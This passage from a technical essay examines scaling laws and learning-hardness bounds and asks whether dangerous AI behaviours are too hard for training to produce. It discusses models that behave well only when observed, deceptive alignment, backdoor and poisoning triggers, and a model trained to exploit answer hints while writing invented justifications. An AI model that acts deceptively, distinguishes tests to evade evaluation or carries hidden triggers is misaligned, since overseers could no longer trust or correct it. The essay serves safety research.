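Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 parity functions, each computed from a different set of 3 bits out of the same 100. Extra input bits indicated which parity applied. With α = 0.4, the most common parity made up about 35 per cent of the examples and the rarest about 0.006 per cent. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Some trained on fresh batches of 20,000 examples for 200,000 steps, others on fixed data sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

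The loss on each parity stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different time for each. The total loss followed a power law in parameters, data and steps. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, solved more of the parities, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents fitted less well. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was 0.45, because rare parities took less time than expected. In theory, a parity that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to learn, but the rule that fitted the measurements gives about 270 times. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which learning time under adaptive optimisers is proportional to a skill's rank. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, an adaptive optimiser, so the Domino model would give an exponent of 0.4 for their test.

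In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) show that measuring one skill can help predict when a network will learn others. In their formula, a network's strength on a skill grows exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency, and then levels off. After they fitted a single constant to a network that learned one parity of 3 bits among 32, the formula predicted when a network would learn each of five such parities. At their α of 0.6, the fifth parity takes about 13 times as long to learn as the first.

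### Evidence from language models

Michaud and colleagues also examined Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Across the six smaller models, the loss fell as N^(−0.083). On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as expected if predicting the token takes a single skill. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual.

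They then looked for the skills themselves by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups with similar gradients. If each group corresponds to a skill, group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the same method gave about −1.1 on parity data they built with an exponent of −1.4.

If the theory held for language models, it would imply how fast scaling adds skills. In the model of Nam and colleagues, the number of skills learned is proportional to C^(1/(α+2)) when a compute budget C is divided optimally between parameters and training time. With α = 0.083, five times as much compute gives about 2.2 times as many skills, and the rarest skill learned is about 2.3 times rarer than the rarest one learned with the original budget. The calculation assumes that all skills are equally hard.

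### Sudden features in gradient descent

The quantization model assumes abrupt learning. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives it from gradient descent. The target is a network with P hidden neurons, each of which responds to its own direction in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. The directions are perpendicular, and neuron p has a strength proportional to p^(−β). The learner is another network with one hidden layer, trained with SGD on fresh examples.

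A single neuron shows where the suddenness comes from. Let s be the squared overlap between a neuron in the learner and the target direction, so that s is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they match. In the paper's main example, s grows at a rate of about 8as² while it is small, where a is the strength of the target neuron. From a random start, s is about 1/d, and the solution is

s(t) = 1/(d − 8at).

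With d = 2,048 and a = 1, the denominator reaches zero at t = 256. The value of s is 0.001 halfway to that point, 0.005 after 90 per cent of the time and 0.05 after 99 per cent, so nearly all the growth happens at the end. The formula stops being accurate once s is large, but Ren and colleagues prove that the remaining growth is fast.

Weaker neurons go through the same process more slowly. With β = 0.8, the thousandth neuron takes about 250 times as long as the first, and learning it reduces the loss about 1/63,000 as much. Together, these drops add up to a smooth power law, with the loss falling as t^(−0.75). A learner with m neurons can recover only about m target neurons, up to logarithmic factors, so the loss eventually levels off unless the width grows too.

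In a simulation with d = 2,048 and P = 1,024, the total loss fell smoothly with compute, at close to the predicted rate. The simulation computed average gradients exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Its P was also larger than the theorem allows, since the theorem requires P to be at most a small, unspecified power of d.

The theorem's number of examples is about d^(r−1) times a polynomial in P, where r is the information exponent, the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with a neuron's response. For d = 2,048, d^(r−1) is about 9 billion when r = 4 and 6×10^29 when r = 10. The information exponent is therefore the size parameter that can make a neuron very hard to learn, but Ren and colleagues give all the neurons in a target the same fixed r and vary only their strengths.

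In an earlier analysis of the same targets, the two layers were trained one after the other, and the width had to grow exponentially as the weakest target neuron got weaker. Ren and colleagues avoid this by training both layers together on the squared error. Once the learner has matched one target neuron, that neuron no longer contributes to the error, so the learner can fit the others without interference from it. The exponential requirement came from the earlier method and its analysis, so removing it did not mean scaling had overcome a hard target.

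### How many features the data can reveal

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, ask what the best possible learner could recover from n noisy examples with unlimited computation. Their target is also a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit responds to one direction in the input, which they call a feature, and feature i has an output weight v_i proportional to i^(−β). They derive that feature i is recoverable only if

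(n/d) × v_i²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a fixed threshold. Δ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and ε is the learner's remaining error. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one at a time, and the learner's overlap with each jumps from zero to a positive value.

The number of recoverable features grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)). With β = 1, learning twice as many features takes four times as many examples, as in the example with α = 1 above. The threshold follows from the learning problem here, rather than being assumed as it was in that example.

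Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks with Adam, on a target with 100 features and 200 inputs. When data was scarce, a network narrower than the target did better than one as wide as the target, because the wider one fitted noise in directions that could not be learned from the data. Even with plenty of data, about 5 per cent of the weakest features remained unlearned. They can't tell whether this is a computational limit or a result of their training settings.

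The derivation relies on unproved assumptions from statistical physics. The simulations that check the theory start the learnable features at their correct values, so they don't test how many features are learnable. The jumps also depend on the target's activation function. For a single feature with the standard ReLU activation, learning has no threshold. In a target with two hidden layers, the first layer and the strongest features of the second appear together in a single jump, so skills won't necessarily arrive one by one.

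A threshold that assumes unlimited computation does not show what training can achieve. Maleki and colleagues describe many problems where, as with parities, the data determines the answer but every statistical query algorithm needs superpolynomially many queries to find it.

### Why larger models keep rare tasks

A small model may fail to learn a rare task however long it trains, even though it could learn that task if trained on it alone. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, attribute this to competition for space in the network. They first study a mixture of linear regression tasks that share one hidden layer of width N. Each task uses several features, and a feature's utility is its importance within the task multiplied by the task's frequency. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

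Suppose one task makes up 99 per cent of the data and another 1 per cent, and feature j has importance 1/j² in both. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of about 0.012 and its tenth 0.0099. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01. A network of width 9 therefore keeps no features of the rare task, and one of width 10 keeps only the first. More data of the same kind doesn't change this. In tests with 32 tasks, the losses matched the rule, and training for ten times as many steps brought no improvement.

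Interference from common tasks hinders learning of the rare task. A narrow network makes some progress whenever it trains on examples of the rare task, but updates for common tasks then overwrite that progress. A wide network already fits the common tasks well, so they produce only weak gradients, and progress on the rare task survives until its next examples arrive.

Huang and colleagues then tested this on OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic. With 100 symbols, each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the models trained on half of them. Across runs, the researchers varied the insertion rate from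 about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and also solved examples they had not trained on. In modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough solved unseen examples. When Huang and colleagues inserted the same number of examples in widely spaced groups, the models did worse, which suggests that they forgot the task between groups.

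For more direct evidence, the researchers measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the direction that improves the task, in runs with 100 comparison examples in every hundredth batch. On a scale where 0 means no alignment and 1 means the same direction, the average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

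Huang and colleagues did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters or runs with unusually large amounts of data per parameter. They note that adding examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

### Rarity and difficulty

These studies support the expectation that larger runs will learn rarer skills in a roughly predictable order. But they vary rarity far more than difficulty. All the parities in Michaud and colleagues' test have the same number of candidate subsets (161,700), as do all those in Nam and colleagues' test (4,960). In Huang and colleagues' regression mixture, even the narrow networks could learn each task in isolation.

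Suppose that a run's data contains parities of k bits among 100, and that learning one takes about 100^(k−1) examples, the number needed to detect its gradient signal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. Counting each example as one token, the next table gives the lowest frequency at which a parity could appear in a run of that size and still have enough examples. The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold in a year, with the growth split equally between parameters and data.

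| Relevant bits (k) | Examples to learn it | Lowest frequency | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 7.4 billion |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 74 million |
| 5 | 100 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 740,000 |
| 6 | 10 billion | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 7 | 1 trillion | 1 in 33 | 1 in 74 |
| 8 | 100 trillion | Out of reach | Out of reach |

After a year of growth, a model can learn skills that are about 2.2 times rarer, or equally rare skills that need 2.2 times as many examples. One more relevant bit requires 100 times as many examples, which takes nearly six years of growth. A parity of 10 bits would need 10^18 examples, 30,000 times the whole data set. Scaling thus reaches moderately harder targets as well as rarer ones, but when the number of examples needed rises exponentially with the number of relevant bits k, each additional bit takes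 years. None of the theories above shows that scaling can overcome a superpolynomial barrier, because in each of them the difficulty of a single target stays bounded or grows only polynomially.

The order is also less predictable when skills depend on one another. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, but suggest that a network of prerequisites may be more realistic. A task can be far easier to learn once a model has learned the intermediate steps, as the experiments with easier examples showed. A skill that looks out of reach on its own could therefore appear soon after the model learns its last prerequisite.

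### Whether a smooth loss gives warning

Total loss is a poor warning signal for a single rare skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it saves 5 bits of loss on each of those tokens. The average loss then falls by 0.000005 bits. If the loss varies by about 3 bits from token to token, the average over a batch of 4 million tokens fluctuates by about 0.0015 bits, 300 times as much. A test set of only the tokens where the skill matters would show the full 5-bit drop.

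Real training runs contain such hidden changes. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose performance on phrases changed abruptly while its overall validation loss fell smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for such changes without choosing the skills in advance, by grouping examples whose losses fall at the same time. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, this grouping separated the digit positions but missed carrying. They found carrying only after also splitting each loss change into contributions from different directions in weight space. The method compares checkpoints from the whole run, so it identifies breakthroughs after they have happened.

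Michaud and colleagues cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and others that attributes some sudden abilities to the way researchers score benchmarks. For example, if a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement on each part can look like a sudden gain. A measure that gives partial credit could provide earlier warning of the ability.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, recommends measuring each known skill separately at every checkpoint. This can reveal a transition that the total loss hides, but the measure may stay flat until the transition begins. In the example from Ren and colleagues, the overlap s grows a hundredfold before it reaches 0.05. An observer who knew the target direction could track that growth and predict the jump, even though the loss would barely change.

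*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict, within a single run, when a capability will appear. Its forecasts rely on known precursors, such as the simpler attention pattern that comes before induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a sequence from earlier in the text. A warning signal that required no labelled examples failed when retested, so the successful forecasts don't show that one can predict a skill nobody has thought to look for.

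Michaud and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to estimate how often a skill would help in the training data and predict from that when a model will learn it. This also requires knowing what to count. Huang and colleagues used artificial tasks partly because a natural task can appear in so many forms that its frequency is hard to measure.

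## What size a dangerous behaviour would have

Predicting when a model will learn a skill requires knowing what to count in the training data. Anyone who argues that a dangerous behaviour is too hard for a model ever to learn needs to know how large the behaviour is, measured in the size parameter of some hardness bound.

### The argument in premises

The safety argument had three lines. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

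1. A model that shows the behaviour has to compute a certain function of its input.
2. That function belongs to a class with a superpolynomial hardness bound.
3. **The behaviour's size parameter is above the crossover size.**
4. The function is about as hard to learn as a typical member of the class.
5. The bound covers the actual training run, including its starting weights and data.

If all five hold, a run at the reference budget won't produce the behaviour. The premise in bold needs a number, and people who make the argument rarely give one.

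For a model that behaves well only when someone is observing it, n could be the length of the context, which ranges from a few hundred tokens to a million. The number of relevant bits, k, would be the number of clues the model has to combine before it gets any signal about whether someone is watching. This description of the behaviour doesn't determine n or k.

The value of k depends on how the clues combine. Suppose ten clues each appear in 70 per cent of tests and 30 per cent of real conversations, independently of one another. A model that counts them can tell tests from real conversations about 90 per cent of the time. Each clue is also informative alone, so a learner can find the ten among 1,000 candidates from a few hundred labelled examples. If the difference between a test and a real conversation were instead the parity of the ten clues (whether an odd or even number were present),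 the learner would have to choose among 2.6×10^23 possible subsets. Evidence about one's surroundings usually adds up, and it is hard to think of a reason for it to behave like a parity.

Many functions would also make a model behave well only when observed. The model could recognise a test from a subtle combination of clues, or from a single phrase that appears in most tests. A bound rules out the behaviour only if it rules out every such function, so the relevant size is that of the one that is easiest to learn.

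### What the parity result leaves open

The impossibility result for parities limits what gradient updates can achieve when each example shows only an input and its parity. A capable language model could still find the parity without any change to its weights. Given slightly more than 1,000 labelled strings of 1,000 bits, it could recognise the problem, recall Gaussian elimination from its training text and write a program to carry it out.

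A model can therefore compute a function that training never put into its weights. Statistical query bounds don't cover this route, but bounds that rest on cryptography also apply to any program a model writes.

Real training may also never meet parity-like problems with a large n. In a parity problem, no path of small improvements leads from a simple rule to the correct one. The skills that language models have learned presumably have such a path, or come with easier examples that create one. A dangerous behaviour that resembles those skills probably does too.

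### Arguments from training incentives

Much of the debate about deceptive alignment doesn't use hardness bounds. Deceptive alignment means that a model performs well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* distinguishes three kinds of model that do well on a training objective:

- An **internally aligned** model has the objective as its own final goal.
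- A **corrigibly aligned** model has a goal that refers to the objective, whatever the model understands it to be.
- A **deceptively aligned** model serves the objective only as a means to another goal.

One argument for expecting deception is that a model may understand enough to deceive before training has corrected its goal. Suppose that the goal already leads to the right action in 99 per cent of cases. Correcting it can improve only the other 1 per cent, so gradient descent corrects it slowly. Meanwhile, a better understanding of the world, including how training works, keeps improving performance, so gradient descent keeps developing it.

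Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, uses the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Pretraining calculates the loss for each token independently, so gradient descent does not favour sacrificing accuracy on one token to improve it on a later one. A slightly longer-term goal would also compete with immediate reward before it became long-term enough to support deception.

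Neither argument includes a size parameter. Evidence about whether training rewards deception doesn't show how large the behaviour is, or vice versa. Deception could be too large to learn even if training rewards it, and it may never appear without that reward, even if it is tiny.

### A trigger that depends on a secret key

Some behaviours have a known size because someone chose it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message carries a valid authentication code, a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret 128-bit key. The training data labels codes as valid or invalid but doesn't contain the key. To recognise valid codes on new messages, the model has to learn a function that the key selects from 2^128 possibilities.

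The size parameter is the length of the key. If testing a key takes 1,000 operations, the crossover size is about 79 bits. A 128-bit key is well above that, provided that nobody knows an attack much faster than trying every key.

This behaviour is hard to learn because of the secret, and a cryptographic trigger that involves no secret can be easy to learn. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, which nobody has found. A model that misbehaves when its input contains the two primes only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048, which takes about a million elementary steps. A tester who wants to set off the trigger would have to find the primes, which would take around 2^112 operations by the usual estimate, or ten million times the reference budget.

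*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, compares deceptive alignment to a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger. In the analogy, ordinary training takes the place of the attacker who inserts the backdoor. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce a precise cryptographic construction, but finds a looser version much more plausible, in which the trigger is hidden simply because people can't follow the network's inner workings. Because the looser version has no key, its size is unknown.

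Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors as a game with an explicit size parameter, the number of input bits n:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of n-bit inputs and an original function from some class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class. It gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
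4. A defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computation can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

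The defender wins by training new models on the suspect function's answers and taking a majority vote of their predictions for the input in question. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A model trained on 20,000 answers mispredicts at most 5 per cent of inputs on average, and the chance that its training data includes an altered answer is at most 2 per cent. The vote is therefore wrong at most about one time in ten.

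Hard-to-learn functions can therefore create a problem for the defender. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, none exists for polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Defence can still be easier than learning. For polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defence takes only as long as evaluating one tree, which is faster than learning it. But a hardness result that seems to make a dangerous behaviour less likely to emerge from training can also remove a guarantee that someone could detect it.

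ARC doubts that the voting defence would work against deceptive alignment. The trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive model's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves. New models trained the same way might also be deceptive.

### A trigger that is a common cue

At the other extreme, a model can misbehave whenever it sees a particular phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many examples it takes to teach a model to respond to such a trigger. The researchers came from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

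Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase into the training data. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. They did not see models learn this from 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, so the result depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

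Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

If the size of the function determines how many examples a model needs, we would expect the number of poisoned documents to stay nearly constant as models grow. The trigger phrase is a single cue, however many parameters the model has. Even if the phrase is several tokens long, each token alone makes gibberish more likely, so the model can learn the phrase piece by piece. As training sets grow, 250 documents become a smaller share of them. If the result holds far beyond the sizes tested, one poisoned token in 79 million would be enough in a run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens.

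Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. One could test this with triggers that depend on the parity of k cues among n = 1,000. The estimate that learning a parity takes n^(k−1) examples suggests about 1,000 documents for two cues, a million for three and a billion for four. If the number of documents needed rose like this, k would be the right measure of a trigger's size.

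The study also doesn't establish that poisoned behaviour lasts. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and the researchers did not test whether triggers survive realistic safety training. They supplied the examples of bad behaviour themselves. Their result shows that a trigger of this size is easy to learn from examples, but ordinary training might never include such examples.

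### A behaviour assembled from learned skills

Sustained deceit is a complex skill. A deceiver has to invent plausible lies, predict what the listener will believe and keep a consistent false story separate from the truth. If a model had to discover all this from scratch, the size of the skill might be an obstacle.

*Interpreting the learning of deceit* concludes that a model is much more likely to reuse deceit it has already learned than to reinvent it. The essay accepts that gradient descent is unlikely to invent deceit during pretraining, since pretending to have a character takes more machinery than having it. But pretraining text contains millions of examples of people deceiving each other, and language models learn to imitate them. Later reinforcement learning only has to connect these existing skills. For example, if hurried human raters give slightly higher scores to flattery, training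 could strengthen a policy that combines flattery with a pretence of honesty.

The added size can be very small. Suppose a pretrained network has a million internal features, each representing a concept or skill, and the new behaviour combines three of them. There are 1.7×10^17 ways to choose three. Even if the combination were a parity, testing every choice at 1,000 operations each would take about one three-millionth of the reference budget. If the behaviour occurs when all three features are active, each feature gives a signal by itself, and the learner needs to test only about three million candidates.

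A bound for training from scratch doesn't account for the head start that pretraining gives. Bounds that rely on symmetry require random starting weights. Statistical query bounds allow any starting weights, but they assume that the target is a random member of the class, chosen independently of those weights. Pretraining breaks this assumption whenever its data contains information about the target.

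Features learned in pretraining can greatly reduce the number of candidates a learner has to consider. For a parity of 10 bits among 1,000, a learner starting from scratch has 2.6×10^23 candidates. If the network already has a feature that computes the parity of nine of the relevant bits, a learner that starts from that feature has only 991 candidates for the tenth. If the network instead has 10,000 features, one of which computes the parity of five of the relevant bits and another the parity of the other five, there are about 50 million pairs to test. Pretraining gives no head start on a secret key that someone generates afterwards.

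*Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* claims that a model first trained on a vast body of text already understands human approval, so fine-tuning can make use of that understanding without changing the model's ultimate goal. The essay assumes that pretraining produces a model that pursues the pretraining objective. A commenter objects that language models are better described as bundles of heuristics. This objection weakens the case for deceptive goals, but a bundle of heuristics can still contain all the skills that deceit requires.

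Experiments show that recent models can easily learn some undesired behaviours. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small model that Google released in 2025, to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without. In its written reasoning, it invented justifications and never mentioned the hints. Copying a hint takes only a very small function, and the model could already write plausible explanations.

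Another example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. Its experiments fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, which produced the strongest effects in earlier work. One setup freezes the original weights and trains only a rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix by the product of two lists of numbers. The largest matrices inside this model's layers are 5,120 by 13,824, so the adapter has at most about 19,000 adjustable numbers.

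The count of 19,000 trained numbers shows how little training had to add to the frozen network, but it isn't a size parameter. Trying every setting of those numbers would be impossible, and training succeeds because the gradient indicates how to change each one.

In both cases, researchers set out to produce the behaviour. The experiments show that training can teach it, but not how often it would arise by accident.

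### Behaviours that a bound can exclude

The safety argument is strongest for a precisely specified target above its crossover size. Suppose someone generates a 128-bit key after pretraining, and training shows the model only examples of valid and invalid codes. If the code is as secure as its designers intend, no run near the reference budget will learn to recognise valid codes on new messages. This holds whether the model uses gradients, written reasoning or programs, because the security assumption covers every method. More parameters and data don't shorten the key, and compute would have to grow fivefold a year for well over a decade to reach the amount needed to break the code.

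For gradient training alone, Edelman and colleagues' bound for parities needs no cryptographic assumption, as long as the network starts without information about the target.

A similar claim about a dangerous behaviour would have to specify the function, the inputs, the training method and the starting weights, and then give a size with its constants. It would also have to account for simpler behaviours that could substitute for the original. For example, a model that can't verify an authentication code could still misbehave whenever a message contains a string that looks like one. This cue is common, and a few hundred examples might be enough to teach the model to respond to it.

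The exclusion also applies only to learning, so someone who has the key can still build the check into a model directly. ARC describes earlier work in which a modified training algorithm uses a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect.

Researchers who want guarantees about real systems also need specific sizes. The research agenda in AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for learning-theoretic guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems instead of idealised ones. The agenda includes finding a way to represent hypotheses about the world so that the best plan, and a bound on how far a learner falls short of it, can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description.

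A polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow at this scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 6.4×10^12 bits at four bits each. For a description of that length, and with constants of 1, a quadratic-time algorithm needs about a twelfth of the reference budget, while a cubic-time algorithm needs 500 billion times the budget.

The agenda also proposes a more empirical approach of defining a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal and finding the scale at which that sign rises sharply. Researchers could look for the sign without first working out the size of the function behind it. But a trend fitted to smaller models would only forecast the behaviour of larger ones, and could not rule out concealment the way a hardness bound can.
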